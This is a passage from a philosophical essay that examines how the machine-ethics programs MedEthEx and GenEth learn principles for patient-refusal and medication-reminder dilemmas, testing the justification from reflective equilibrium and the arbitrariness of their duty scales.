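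Another objection in the survey is that declining to act is itself a moral choice. If society keeps autonomous cars off the road until ethicists agree about every possible crash, accidents that those cars would have prevented will still happen. The objection is serious for a care robot, because a resident it does not remind may miss a dose. It is less serious for an adviser, because an adviser can pass a disputed decision back to its user, who would have had to decide anyway. Anderson and colleagues gave this as one reason for building advisers first.

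But MedEthEx cannot do this. Its training module takes one correct action per case, so if three ethicists split two to one, the program stores the answer that somebody entered and does not record the disagreement. The finished rule recommends an action in all 18 cases, including the two that its training left open. To follow the Andersons' own restriction, the program would have to store each ethicist's verdict separately and give no advice when the verdicts conflict.

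## Reflective equilibrium as the justification

Anderson and colleagues justify trusting the learned rule by appealing to John Rawls's reflective equilibrium. They write that their method "essentially adopts" this approach and that the rule in turn "gives credence" to it. They cite a paper Rawls published in 1951, twenty years before *A Theory of Justice*, so it is fair to judge MedEthEx by the early version of the method as well as the later ones.

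### What Rawls proposed in 1951

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) asked whether there is a reasonable procedure for deciding, at least in some cases, which competing interests should prevail. He compared ethics with inductive logic, the study of how well evidence supports a theory. We trust rules for weighing evidence partly because they match the judgments careful investigators already make, and he hoped to find moral principles in a similar way.

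Rawls began with competent judges. They need only ordinary intelligence, but they must know the facts of the case, be willing to change their minds, know their own biases, and be able to imagine each person's interests as their own. Rawls did not define competence by the principles a judge accepts, because he later used the judges' verdicts as a reason for accepting principles.

Only some of their verdicts count as considered judgments. Rawls set seven conditions:

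- the judge will not suffer for the verdict;
- the judge does not stand to gain from it;
- the conflict of interests is real, not hypothetical, and preferably ordinary and not too difficult;
- the judge has looked into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to be heard;
- the judge feels certain;
- competent judges at other times and places give the same verdict on similar cases;
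- the judge does not reach the verdict by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles.

The next step is to find what Rawls called an explication of these judgments, a set of principles that would lead any competent person who deliberately applied them to the same verdict in each case. The set should contain as few principles as possible, stated in ordinary language.

MedEthEx does something very similar. Anderson and Anderson believe its principle was implicit in ethicists' judgments but nobody had stated it before. A program can mechanise the search for a principle once people have supplied the cases, the duties and the verdicts, although Rawls warned that there are no mechanical methods for discovering principles.

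For Rawls, however, matching the judgments was only one of four tests. Competent judges must also come to accept the principle after open discussion, and it must help settle cases people had found difficult. Finally, when the principle conflicts with a considered judgment, the judges must sometimes decide on reflection that the judgment was wrong. Rawls's example is blaming people for traits they could not have changed even if they had chosen to. When someone points out that this conflicts with a rule we accept, we often withdraw the blame.

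### Narrow and wide equilibrium

*A Theory of Justice* (1971) made this two-way adjustment the centre of the method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes two forms. In a narrow equilibrium, the principles match the person's initial judgments, with only minor irregularities smoothed out. To reach a wide equilibrium, the person must also consider rival principles and the arguments for and against them, and be willing to revise any judgment.

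In *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (first published in 1979), Daniels (1996) explains why a narrow equilibrium is not enough. Our judgments may only reflect our class, culture, self-interest or a historical accident, and a principle that fits them would share the fault. Daniels therefore adds background theories, such as a theory of what a person is or of the role of morality in society. These theories must have some support apart from the judgments that the principles already fit, because otherwise the same judgments would be counted twice.

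The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the pure form of wide equilibrium impossibly demanding, and Rawls compared his principles with only a few familiar alternatives. Nobody has completed the process, so it would be unfair to fault MedEthEx for not doing so, but it is fair to ask whether the program ever revises anything besides its rule.

### The argument in four steps

The team does not set out its argument formally, but it amounts to this:

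1. Ethicists' judgments about clear cases are evidence of what is right.
2. A principle that fits those judgments and survives further cases is justified.
3. Inductive logic programming, together with testing on further cases, carries out this process.
4. Therefore the learned principle is justified.

### Are ethicists' judgments evidence?

Hooker and Kim reject moral intuition as the starting point. They argue that an intuition may be part of ethical reasoning but is not an argument, and that morally irrelevant features of a situation can influence it. They also deny that professional ethicists do better than other people, though they concede in a footnote that the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and does not test their intuitions directly. They think it makes little sense to train machines on human moral intuition if people want the machines partly because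 human judgment is unreliable, as with self-driving cars.

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) supply some of the missing evidence, citing five studies for the claim that professional ethicists' judgments are as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as lay people's. They also object on logical grounds that describing what people believe does not establish what anyone ought to do. A machine that learns from people's judgments therefore needs independently defensible principles for assessing its training data, and learning those principles from the same data would be viciously circular.

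The Andersons can reply with Ross's comparison of thoughtful people's convictions to sense perceptions, the data of natural science. Scientists know that their senses sometimes mislead them, but instead of giving up observation they repeat it, compare observers and use theory to explain the errors. Evidence that ethicists are sometimes biased is likewise a reason to check their judgments, and it counts less against their verdicts on easy cases than on hard ones. The comparison also partly answers the logical objection, because the Andersons need ethicists' beliefs only to be evidence of what is right, not to entail it.

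The analogy between moral convictions and observations has limits. We have a good account of how light from an object produces a perception of it, and instruments that can check what we see, but no comparable account of how moral judgments track moral facts. If convictions are like observations, a good theory should also sometimes lead us to reject one. Ross accepted this, but MedEthEx's learner cannot reject a conviction.

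Other defenders of Rawls's method also appeal to checks on judgments. O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, argues that Rawls relies on judgments that competent judges share, not on intuitions as such, and that some appeal to moral consensus is unavoidable. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* holds that considered judgments have enough initial credibility, and that background theories and other people's beliefs can remove bias from them. These defences would help the Andersons more if MedEthEx's verdicts had gone through such checks.

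The verdicts also fall short of Rawls's conditions. The team allowed itself to invent dilemmas as well as find them, whereas Rawls excluded hypothetical cases. No patient had a chance to state his side. So few people gave the verdicts that it is hard to tell whether other competent judges would agree.

The team defends its verdict on the religious patient who refuses the antibiotic by citing the same principle about fully autonomous decisions that the strong autonomy clause restates. Rawls excluded such verdicts because we cannot honestly test a principle against a judgment we reached by applying it. The team could answer that he allowed judges to use common-sense rules, such as keeping promises, and that respecting informed refusals has become such a rule in medicine. The verdict would then be admissible, but it would still add little support for the clause.

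Rawls might also have questioned the choice of judges. In a 2011 passage that Hooker and Kim quote, the Andersons say that thinking long and deeply about ethics gives people expertise, and that ordinary people are unlikely to be the best judges of dilemmas. Rawls thought normally intelligent people have moral insight too. Professional training may even be a disadvantage under his last condition, since ethicists are the most likely to apply principles consciously.

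### Can machine ethics do without intuitions?

Hooker and Kim's alternative starts from the idea that people act for reasons. An action plan has the form "if these reasons apply, do this", and if the reasons justify the action for one person, they justify it for anyone to whom they apply. Hooker and Kim derive three requirements from this.

The generalization principle requires that the reasons for an action could still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted on them. Suppose you steal a watch because you want one and can get away with it. If everyone in that position did the same, the shop would lock its watches away, and you could no longer get away with it. The joint autonomy principle forbids plans that interfere with other people's coherent plans. Among the actions that pass both tests, the utilitarian principle requires one that the agent can rationally believe will produce at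 least as much utility as any other.

Hooker and Kim apply their principles to a medication reminder. A patient refuses a drug that would make him slightly more comfortable, and the system must decide whether to tell the overseer. The Andersons say it should not, because telling would violate the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim reply that the patient may dislike the report, but it doesn't stop him from doing anything he plans to do. They assume that notifying the overseer produces more utility, so their principles favour it. If the patient would lose privileges he wanted to use because of a report, the institution would need his informed consent to the reporting policy in advance.

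The same reasoning would greatly affect MedEthEx. A patient whose doctor asks him to reconsider can normally still refuse, so respect for autonomy would not count against trying again, even with the religious patient. The answer would depend on whether another conversation could be expected to do more good than harm. When an infection will probably kill the patient, even a small chance of persuading him might justify trying again.

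Some readers will see this as an improvement. Others will think it shows that Hooker and Kim's account of autonomy leaves something out, perhaps that repeated pressure can be disrespectful without stopping anyone from acting. The second group would be using a judgment about a case as evidence against a principle, just as the Andersons do.

Hooker and Kim say they have removed any reliance on moral intuition, but their examples make this doubtful. They call pulling a pedestrian off a street with no cars coming an "obvious violation of autonomy", but say that pulling her out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed is not a violation. They derive both results from their definitions. But they don't analyse the concept of interference, because they consider it clear enough for practical purposes, so users of the system must still judge what counts as interference, and intuition keeps a role, though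 a smaller one.

### "Needed exceptions" and utilitarianism

The Andersons prefer prima facie duties partly because they allow for "needed exceptions" to single-principle theories. In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, Lucas and Comstock (2015) object from the utilitarian side that this begs the question. An exception is needed only if the judgment that calls for it is correct, and a utilitarian may deny that it is. In an earlier manuscript of the chapter, they only asked whether the claim might be question-begging, but they make the charge outright in the published abstract.

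They propose a different theory, satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism, on which happiness is the only good and an action is right if its result is good enough, even if it isn't the best possible. Their imagined program, HedonMed, would at first give much the same advice as the Andersons' elder-care system. When it lacked time or information, it would use rules of thumb that resemble Ross's duties. As its information improved, its advice might diverge from expert opinion. It would treat autonomy as an important part of a patient's welfare, but would override it on the rare occasions when welfare required it.

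The charge succeeds if the Andersons use MedEthEx as evidence favoring prima facie duties over utilitarianism. They had already rejected utilitarianism as counterintuitive when they scored autonomy separately from welfare and entered their verdict on the religious patient. The program must reproduce this verdict, so its results cannot show that the verdict was a mistake.

But the charge does not show that the exceptions are unjustified. Lucas and Comstock agree that moral theory must begin with considered judgments. They disagree with the Andersons about whether a theory may later override so many of those judgments that the duties disappear. Wide reflective equilibrium leaves this open, since a person could begin with Ross's duties and end up a utilitarian.

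### When a principle fits

If the ethicists' verdicts are good evidence, the learned rule's fit with them counts in its favor. A doctor can also understand the rule when someone puts it into ordinary language. Its narrowness is not an objection, because Rawls expected ethics to progress by finding satisfactory principles for limited areas first.

Rawls's other tests are harder for MedEthEx to pass. In a later test, the Andersons asked five ethicists to choose actions in particular cases, not to criticise the principle. The team trained MedEthEx on cases they considered settled, so the principle has not resolved a dispute. The Andersons hope that making the features of a dilemma explicit will settle some contentious cases, or at least show where the disagreement lies. That would be a success by Rawls's standards, but MedEthEx did not achieve it.

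Medicine also illustrates Daniels's worry about historical accident. Before medicine moved away from paternalism, a panel of doctors might have said "try again" in all four of the journal paper's training cases. A paternalistic rule with one clause, "choose the action that is better on beneficence by at least 1", would fit those verdicts perfectly. It would fit its training data as well as MedEthEx's four-clause rule fits its own.

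The Andersons themselves give a more serious example when they argue against moral relativism. They point out that people now generally accept that slavery is wrong, although they once did not. This supports the idea that moral views can improve, but it also means that agreement at a given time can be badly mistaken, and a principle that merely fits that agreement will be mistaken too.

Background theories could help justify the learned rule, but the team's theory of autonomy isn't fully independent of it. The idea that fully autonomous refusals deserve special respect already shaped the verdicts and the duty levels, so using it to defend the rule would count it twice. Evidence about how patients feel after a doctor questions their refusal would be more independent, as would a theory of when persuasion becomes disrespectful.

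### What the algorithm can revise

The comparison with reflective equilibrium is weakest at the point where the algorithm enters:

| What might be mistaken | MedEthEx's learner | A person seeking wide equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Revises it until it fits every example | Can revise it |
| A verdict | Keeps it fixed | Can withdraw it |
| A duty level | Keeps it fixed | Can score the case again |
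| The list of duties | Keeps it fixed | Can add, remove or redefine a duty |

Anderson and colleagues call the refinement of clauses in response to new cases "in the spirit of reflective equilibrium". This is correct but incomplete, because it describes adjustment in only one direction. Their 2009 account has the same gap. The method there is to generalise from intuitions, test the result on further cases, and repeat until the principle agrees with intuition.

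The ethicist could supply the other direction of reflective equilibrium by revising her judgments in light of the learned rule. She chooses the duties, assigns the levels and enters the verdicts, so if part of the rule seemed odd to her, she could decide that one of her verdicts was wrong. A short, readable rule would make this easier. On this view, she and the program carry out the method together, and the program shows her what her verdicts commit her to.

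Reflective equilibrium is the best defence of the team's claim, but the journal paper does not report that anyone carried it out. It describes refining the principle to reflect ethicists' intuitions, but does not mention anyone changing a verdict or duty level after seeing the rule.

The Andersons' later plans go further, because the machine and the ethicist would work out the duties and levels together. If two dilemmas have the same profile but ethicists recommend different actions, the Andersons conclude that the description must lack a relevant feature or need finer levels. They do not mention that the ethicists might be wrong about one of the dilemmas. Unless that possibility is considered, a biased verdict could lead the system to add a distinction that makes the bias look principled.

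### What changing a verdict would do

A small calculation shows what two-way revision could look like in MedEthEx. It keeps the published duty levels of the four training cases, changes one or two of the verdicts, and counts the fewest clauses that would fit the results. As in the journal version, each clause can only set minimums for the duty differentials.

| Verdicts changed | Fewest clauses | A rule that fits |
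|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | The learned rule |
| Virus: try again | 2 | Accept fully autonomous refusals; try again with others if treatment would bring any benefit |
| Virus and religious belief: try again | 1 | Choose the action that is better on beneficence |
| Cancer and facial growth: accept | 1 | Choose the action that respects autonomy more |

Changing the virus verdict halves the number of clauses, while changing any other single verdict leaves three. Rawls counted simplicity in favour of an explication, so an ethicist who saw the table would have a reason to reconsider her verdict on the patient who refuses a drug for his symptoms. She would probably keep it, because pressing him for such a small benefit seems disproportionate. She would then have compared her verdict with a simpler alternative and decided that it justified the extra clauses.

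The table also shows why simplicity and fit aren't enough. The two one-clause rules are equally simple, and each requires changing two verdicts, but one always favours the patient's welfare and the other always favours his autonomy. To choose between them, we would need arguments about why autonomy matters, which is the role of Daniels's background theories.

Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun published a formal model of such trade-offs in 2021. Their model represents a person's position as a set of commitments and a theory, and adjusts each to the other in turn. It weighs how well the theory accounts for the commitments, how systematic the theory is, and how faithful the current commitments are to the original ones. In these terms, MedEthEx gives complete priority to faithfulness, because it never discards a verdict to gain simplicity.

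The Andersons also returned to reflective equilibrium in 2022, when they joined a group led by Edmond Awad in proposing "computational ethics", a research programme built around a computational version of the method. It aims to inform the design of ethical machines and to describe human moral judgment in computational terms. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) propose a multi-step method that combines top-down and bottom-up approaches, with kidney transplant allocation as their test case. They are concerned with ignorance, confusion and bias in moral judgment, which MedEthEx's learner would reproduce if they affected its training verdicts.

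### Does the result support Rawls?

Anderson and colleagues say the result gives credence to reflective equilibrium because they abstracted a principle from particular cases, tested it on further cases and found it plausible. But the learner could have produced a rule from many other sets of verdicts. There are 16 ways to answer the four training cases, and clauses like those in the journal version can fit ten of them, including accepting every refusal and accepting none. They cannot fit the other six, in which the doctor accepts the refusal of chemotherapy or surgery but tries again with the virus patient, who has less to lose.

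The existence of a rule is therefore weak evidence for the method. The rule's plausibility adds some support, since a rule can fit every verdict and still look absurd when written down. That support is limited, though, because the people who found the rule plausible largely shared the intuitions that produced it.

Rawls's method would be better supported if a principle learned from agreed cases helped ethicists settle a disputed case, or persuaded them to withdraw a verdict for reasons they accepted. The later test with five ethicists was a chance to try this, because some of them disagreed with the system about refusals of treatment. The Andersons could have shown those ethicists the principle and the cases behind it, then asked whether they wanted to change their answers or reject the principle.

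## The objection that the duty scales are arbitrary

An ethicist who trains MedEthEx enters more than a verdict on each case. She also enters the duty levels. The program never sees the patient, only these integers, so a critic who accepts every verdict can still object to the scale:

- nobody has given a reason for a range from -2 to +2;
- one step on one duty may not be worth as much as one step on another;
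- a single number combines how intense an effect is, how long it lasts and how many people it affects;
- whoever assigns the levels may already have decided the case.

### Why five levels?

Anderson and colleagues state the range of the duty scales in one sentence, without arguing for it. They could have chosen three levels or eleven. The Andersons have since conceded the point. In *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (2011), they call the duties in their earlier work "assumed" and the range "stipulated", in a passage that Hooker and Kim quote. In their 2013 paper on a later program, *GENETH*, they add that assuming particular duties and ranges had biased the learner towards them.

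The 18 answers of the refusal dilemma allow a rough check of whether the scales suit their purpose, even though nobody derived them. Beneficence needs its five levels, because a doctor should accept a confused refusal when treatment would bring some benefit but not when the benefit would be significant. Three levels would have been enough for nonmaleficence, because replacing "some harm" with "severe harm" never changes the advice under the learned rule. The dilemma would then have had 12 cases instead of 18.

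### What the integers have to measure

Scales differ in how much information their numbers carry. The finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale, which gives only an order. They show who beat whom but not by how much, and any other numbers in the same order would do as well. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale, on which equal differences represent equal amounts, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. The zero point and the size of a degree are conventions, and equal differences remain equal when we convert to Fahrenheit.

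The team's definitions only put the duty levels in order. Severe harm is worse than some harm, but the definitions don't specify how much worse. The duty differential requires more than an order because it subtracts one level from another. Suppose that one action scores +2 and its alternative 0, while in another case the scores are +1 and -1. Both differentials are 2, so a clause that requires a lead of 2 treats the two cases alike. That is correct only if the step from +1 to +2 is as large as the step from -1 to 0. A threshold on differentials therefore needs an interval scale for the duty in question, unless any lead satisfies the threshold, as with the harm clause's minimum of 1.

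The threshold does not need a common unit for different duties, though. Each clause compares harm with harm, benefit with benefit and autonomy with autonomy, without adding them up. A hospital could measure harm in days of illness and benefit in points on a questionnaire, and the clauses would work as before once it restated each minimum in the new units. A weighted sum can also combine different units, because the weights convert one into another. Only an unweighted sum requires a step of harm to equal a step of benefit.

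The objection that steps on different duty scales may be unequal undermines the claim that the learned rule supports Ross's ranking of nonmaleficence above beneficence, but not the rule itself. If "some harm" usually means a week of fever and "some improvement" usually means a little less itching, the rule's threshold for harm might be lower only because a step of harm is larger than a step of improvement.

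### Intensity, duration and numbers in one score

Anderson and colleagues write that they "initially combined" intensity, duration and the number of people affected into the level of a duty, which suggests that they meant to separate them later. They give no formula for combining them, so whoever answers the program's questions has to decide whether an hour of agony and a month of mild discomfort are both "some harm" or whether the agony is "severe".

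The refusal dilemma concerns a single patient, so the number of people affected does not matter there. Hooker and Kim consider a case where it does. They imagine a company that testifies falsely against a manager whom others have unjustly accused of fraud. Her imprisonment satisfies the media and raises the share price. If ten thousand people benefit by one unit each, they argue, the Andersons' system can forbid the plan only by scoring the violation of her autonomy at -10,001. With only one shareholder, -2 would be enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people stand to gain.

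MedEthEx neither adds benefits across people nor adds the duties together, though their argument assumes it does both. Its scale for beneficence stops at +2, and its strong autonomy clause lets a lead of 3 on autonomy override any loss on the other duties. Sending an innocent woman to prison would presumably score -2 on autonomy, and leaving her alone at least +1, so the clause would favor leaving her alone no matter how many shareholders there were.

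A better form of the objection concerns the cap at +2. If a benefit to one person is already significant, the same benefit to ten thousand people gets the same score, so the program can't distinguish the two situations. The manager's protection also depends on where the scale ends. The strong autonomy clause has a minimum of -4 for beneficence, which means "no limit" only because no differential can be lower than -4. The verdict on the religious patient showed that his autonomy outweighs the worst losses one patient can suffer on this scale, but it didn't cover the losses of ten thousand people. If the team extended the scale to count people, they would have to decide whether -4 had meant "this much" or "any amount", and their training cases would not settle which.

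The Andersons later defended part of this arrangement. In the 2014 paper on *GENETH*, they describe time and probability as "meta-features", which affect the value of a feature but may not belong in an ethical principle. Other components of the machine would estimate the size and likelihood of the harm at a given moment, and the principle would compare the results. This is sensible for a medication reminder, where the harm from a missed dose grows by the hour. But the formula that turns hours and probabilities into a level can change the machine's choice as much as the principle does, and the ethicists' verdicts train only the principle.

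### Deciding the case while scoring it

According to the passage Hooker and Kim quote, the Andersons used ethicists' intuitions to decide both the duty levels and which actions were preferable. An ethicist who is sure that the doctor should try again with a patient may therefore be quicker to judge the harm severe or the patient's refusal doubtful. The rule would then fit her verdict partly because she had described the case to suit that verdict.

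The same thing can happen when a doctor uses the finished program, and the 18 answers show that the advice depends most on her judgment of whether the refusal is fully autonomous. In seven of the nine combinations of harm and benefit, the advice changes if she changes only that judgment. Moving harm by one step changes the advice in only two of 12 possible comparisons, and moving benefit by one step changes it in only one of 12.

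The most influential judgment also has the least medical content. Whether an infection will probably kill the patient is a question of fact, and a doctor can answer it without prejudging the moral question. But she makes a partly moral judgment when she decides whether the patient understands his situation *sufficiently* or is *sufficiently* free of fear. Some bioethicists hold that a patient needs to understand more when more is at stake. A doctor who agrees will require more understanding from a patient who risks death than from one who risks a cold, so her score for autonomy will already include the harm. The rule then counts the harm again under nonmaleficence.

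The team's questions about understanding, pressure and fear limit this freedom but don't remove it. A doctor must at least say what is wrong with the patient's decision. But if she wants to argue with the religious patient, she can describe his belief as a value that he will probably give up, and the program will then recommend trying again.

### Do linear weights really fail?

The exact size of the integers matters most in the team's argument for choosing inductive logic programming over linear weights. In the 2014 paper on GenEth, the Andersons write that they had "proved formally" that weights are insufficient.

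The four training cases of the journal paper do yield a proof. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. In each case, the weighted differentials must add up to more than zero when the correct action comes first:

| Training case | Correct action | Differentials | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious belief, lethal infection | Accept | (-4, -4, 3) | 3*a* > 4*n* + 4*b* |
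| False rumours, symptoms of a virus | Accept | (0, -2, 2) | 2*a* > 2*b* |
| Denial of cancer | Try again | (2, 2, -2) | 2*n* + 2*b* > 2*a* |
| Resignation to a facial growth | Try again | (0, 4, -2) | 4*b* > 2*a* |

As before, the religious and cancer cases require 4*n* + 4*b* to be less than 3*a* and more than 4*a*, so *a* must be negative.

The virus case requires 2*b* to be less than 2*a*, and halving the inequality from the growth case shows that 2*b* must be more than *a*. So 2*a* is more than *a*, which means *a* is positive. But *a* must also be negative, so no three weights fit all four cases. This proof does not assume that the weights are positive.

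However, it does use the exact differentials, and a different scale can reverse the result. The calculations that follow are not the team's. Suppose that accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +6 instead of +2. Its differential would rise from 3 to 7, and every other number would stay the same. Weights of 1 for autonomy, 1.1 for nonmaleficence and 0.6 for beneficence would then reproduce all 18 answers. For a refusal that is not fully autonomous, the weighted sums with accepting as the first action are:

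| Harm that treatment would prevent | No improvement in quality of life | Some improvement | Significant improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.8 | -0.4 |
| Some | -0.2 | -1.4 | -2.6 |
| Severe | -2.4 | -3.6 | -4.8 |

The doctor should accept the refusal if the sum is positive and try again if it is negative. The sum is positive in the two cases where MedEthEx's advice is to accept a doubtful refusal. If the refusal is fully autonomous, every sum rises by 5, so the lowest becomes 0.2 and the doctor should accept in all nine cases.

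Seven is the smallest whole number that works. To match the learned rule on doubtful refusals, *n* must be more than *a*, so that some harm alone justifies trying again, and *b* must be more than half of *a*. In the worst case for a fully autonomous refusal, the losses then exceed 6*a*, so only a differential above 6 can outweigh them.

A much smaller change has nearly the same effect, which matters because a defender of the team could reply that +6 is far off their scale and that anyone can make weights fit by inflating a number. Suppose that accepting a doubtful refusal scored 0 instead of +1, because going along with a false belief neither respects nor violates the patient's autonomy. The differential for such refusals would fall from 2 to 1. Weights of 10 for autonomy, 3 for nonmaleficence and 4 for beneficence would then fit all four training cases and agree with the learned rule in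 17 of the 18 cases. The exception is a doubtful refusal of treatment that would prevent some harm and bring no other benefit, one of the two cases that the ethicists' verdicts had left open.

Weights can reproduce the answers even on the published scale if the program also uses a fixed threshold. With weights of 16 for autonomy, 3 for nonmaleficence and 2 for beneficence, a program that accepts the refusal only if the weighted sum is more than 27 gives all 18 answers correctly. Because the threshold applies to accepting and not to trying again, the formula no longer defines a general relation between any two actions, as "supersedes" does. This matters little for a program that only ever compares these two actions.

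The team's claim is therefore true of a plain weighted sum on the scale they chose, but this doesn't show that weights can't express how the duties are related. To show that, they would have to defend the spacing of the autonomy levels. On their scale, the gap between accepting a confused refusal and accepting an informed one is exactly half the gap between arguing with a confused patient and giving in to him. They offer no evidence for this ratio, and it is hard to imagine what the evidence would be.

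### The rule without numbers

The learned rule is much less sensitive to the spacing between scale levels than the argument against weights is. The two actions in the refusal dilemma get equal and opposite scores for harm and for benefit, so each of those differentials is twice a level and contains no information beyond a label such as "none", "some" or "severe". The differential for autonomy also depends on a single label, whether the refusal is fully autonomous. The plain-language version of the rule, which uses only these labels, is therefore complete. Following it requires no subtraction, so an ordinal scale is enough, provided the labels have definite meanings.

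It follows that the team could have used quite different integers and obtained the same advice, provided that they kept the order and trained the program again. Suppose that some harm scored 1 and severe harm 10, that some benefit scored 3 and significant benefit 4, and that accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +9. If the learner again placed each minimum one step above the value it had to exclude, it would produce the following clauses:

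| Clause | Minimums on the published scale | Minimums on the altered scale |
|---|---|---|
| Strong autonomy | Autonomy 3 | Autonomy 3 |
| Small stakes | Nonmaleficence -1, beneficence -3, autonomy -1 | Nonmaleficence -1, beneficence -7, autonomy -1 |
| Harm | Nonmaleficence 1, autonomy -2 | Nonmaleficence 1, autonomy -9 |
| Benefit | Beneficence 3, autonomy -2 | Beneficence 7, autonomy -9 |

The 18 answers are the same in both columns, but the program has to be retrained when the levels change. If a hospital changed the levels but kept the old minimums, the drug for the virus would have a beneficence differential of 6, above the old minimum of 3, and the program would recommend arguing with a patient whose refusal the doctor should accept.

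The best reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that, although the particular integers are arbitrary, only their order affects the advice within this dilemma. Oddly, the team's case for its learning method depends on the spacing of the levels, even though the rule that the method produced doesn't depend on it.

The reply holds only if each differential reflects a single label. The driving example in the 2014 paper on GenEth is an exception. A driver alone in her car starts to brake as she approaches a bale of hay. She can't change lanes, and the vehicle behind is so close that it will hit her if the car brakes suddenly. The ethicist scores taking control of the car at -1 on preventing a collision and leaving the driver in control at -2, so the differential is 1. Symmetrical scores can't produce this differential because they always differ by an even number.

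The principle that GenEth learned from this and five other driving cases includes a clause that depends on the size of a difference in scores. It favours taking control if this keeps the car closer to the speed limit and is worse by no more than 1 at preventing imminent harm to people. Suppose that taking control of a speeding car would make an injury slightly more likely. Under this clause, the car should take control if the ethicist scores the added danger as one step, but the clause does not apply if she scores it as two. Both scores put the two actions in the same order, so an ordinal scale is no longer enough to determine what the car should do.

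### A problem that rival programs share

The Andersons' utilitarian critics admit that they face the same difficulty. In the manuscript of *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, they imagine that John arrives fifteen minutes late for George's wedding and offers him $15 to make up for it. George has every reason to be offended, and a higher rate per minute would not help, because John seems not to understand what friendship is. The example supports the view that some values don't convert into numbers at all.

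Lucas and Comstock reply that anyone who builds ethics into a machine has to work out how to put numbers on values, so the difficulty is no reason to prefer Ross's duties to utilitarianism. They also doubt that the difficulty is fatal. A patient asked to rate his pain from 1 to 10 may find the question frustrating, but after some thought he can usually give a number or a range.

The comparison with pain supports little more than an ordinal scale. If a patient rates his pain 6 in the morning and 4 in the evening, the doctor learns that it has eased. She doesn't learn whether he gained as much relief as someone whose pain fell from 10 to 8, let alone how that relief compares with losing some control over his own care. An ordinal scale is enough for the refusal dilemma, but not for the program that Lucas and Comstock imagine, which has to add up happiness and unhappiness across everyone affected.

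The problem affects some kinds of machine ethics less than others. Hooker and Kim's tests of whether a plan can be generalised and whether it interferes with other people's plans have yes-or-no answers, so they need no scale. Only their utilitarian principle needs quantities, because it compares the expected utility of the actions that remain after these tests.

Lucas and Comstock also make the Andersons' scale look more fragile than it is. They describe EthEl, which uses MedEthEx's rule, as adding up the three levels for each action and choosing the action with the higher total. This would require a common unit for all the duties. It would also give the wrong results on some of the rule's training cases. For the religious patient, accepting totals -2 and trying again totals 3, so the program would tell the doctor to try again. For the patient with the virus, both actions total 0, so the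 program could not choose between them. The program would give the ethicists' answer only for the cancer patient and the man with the facial growth.

They are more convincing when they call how a program gets its first values "a critical and controversial matter", a description they also apply to their own proposal.

### Scales that grow out of cases

The Andersons responded by no longer fixing the scale in advance. As the subtitle of their 2011 chapter indicates, the machine would instead learn the ethically relevant features of a dilemma, the duties, and the principle through a dialogue with ethicists. GenEth, which implements this approach, assumes only that there are such features, that an action can have them to a greater or lesser degree, and that each feature gives rise to a duty to increase or reduce that feature.

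In 2013 the Andersons tested GenEth by having it rediscover their earlier principle in the dilemma of whether to notify an overseer about a missed dose. The dialogue went as follows:

1. Missing the dose will harm the patient. The ethicist's answer is to notify, and she names harm as the reason. GenEth infers a duty to minimise harm and gives it the narrowest possible range, from -1 to +1.
2. The drug would only make the patient a little more comfortable. The answer is not to notify. The sole feature entered for this case is benefit, which favours notifying, and GenEth requires the better action to do better on at least one duty. It therefore asks what else is relevant, and the ethicist adds respect for autonomy.
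3. The drug would relieve debilitating symptoms. The answer is to notify, but the levels are the same as in the previous case, where the answer was the opposite. GenEth reports a contradiction. The ethicist resolves it by widening the range for benefit, so that relief from debilitating symptoms scores +2.

At this point GenEth had the three duties of the earlier work and a principle that, according to the Andersons, gives equivalent answers for this dilemma. They then added a case in which the drug would again bring only a small benefit, but the patient does not respond to the reminder at all. The answer in this case, to notify, contradicted the second case, so the ethicist added a fourth duty, to maximise interaction with the patient.

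Each distinction on the scale can be traced to a pair of cases that someone wanted to treat differently, which largely answers the objection that the range has no derivation. Benefit has five levels because two verdicts would otherwise conflict, and harm has three because no case required more. The range still depends on which cases the ethicist considers, but she can widen it when a new case requires it.

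GenEth does not make the steps between levels equal. In the third case, the ethicist could have scored the larger benefit at +5 instead of +2, and the program would have learned different minimums but given the same answers to the same cases. The choice of numbers is harmless as long as the two actions have mirrored scores. When they don't, as with the bale of hay, the spacing matters, and a bad choice may never produce a contradiction between verdicts that would reveal it. The Andersons listed dilemmas without this symmetry as future work in 2013. Their 2014 driving example shows that GenEth can learn from such dilemmas, but not that the distances between the levels mean anything.

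The worry that the scorer has already decided the case is more serious for GenEth. In MedEthEx, the team at least defined each integer before applying the definitions to the patients. In GenEth, the ethicist adjusts the levels and adds duties so that her verdicts no longer conflict. The result is a useful record of the distinctions she draws, but its agreement with her verdicts can't confirm that she scored the cases correctly, because she chose the scores to produce that agreement.

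The case of the silent patient shows how much freedom the ethicist has in choosing levels. The ethicist scored notifying the overseer as a violation of the patient's autonomy, just as if the patient had refused. One could equally say that a patient who has not answered has not made a decision, so notifying the overseer neither respects nor violates his autonomy. If the ethicist had given both actions a level of 0 for autonomy, the case would not have contradicted the earlier one, and three duties would have been enough to fit all four verdicts. The published principle has a fourth duty because the ethicist changed the list of duties instead of reconsidering a level.

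For the same reason, GenEth can't fully do what the Andersons claim in the 2014 paper, which is to show precisely whether ethicists who disagree see different features, different degrees of those features or different relative weights. Suppose one ethicist would notify the overseer about a patient who refuses a drug for his discomfort, and another would not. The first may think the discomfort is worse than the second does, or she may think a smaller benefit is enough to justify notifying. Either explanation fits her verdict, and she can enter the case either way. To tell the two apart, the ethicists must first agree on what a +1 and a +2 for benefit look like in a patient. MedEthEx came with such definitions, but GenEth's users have to write their own.

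## Other methods applied to the same balancing problem

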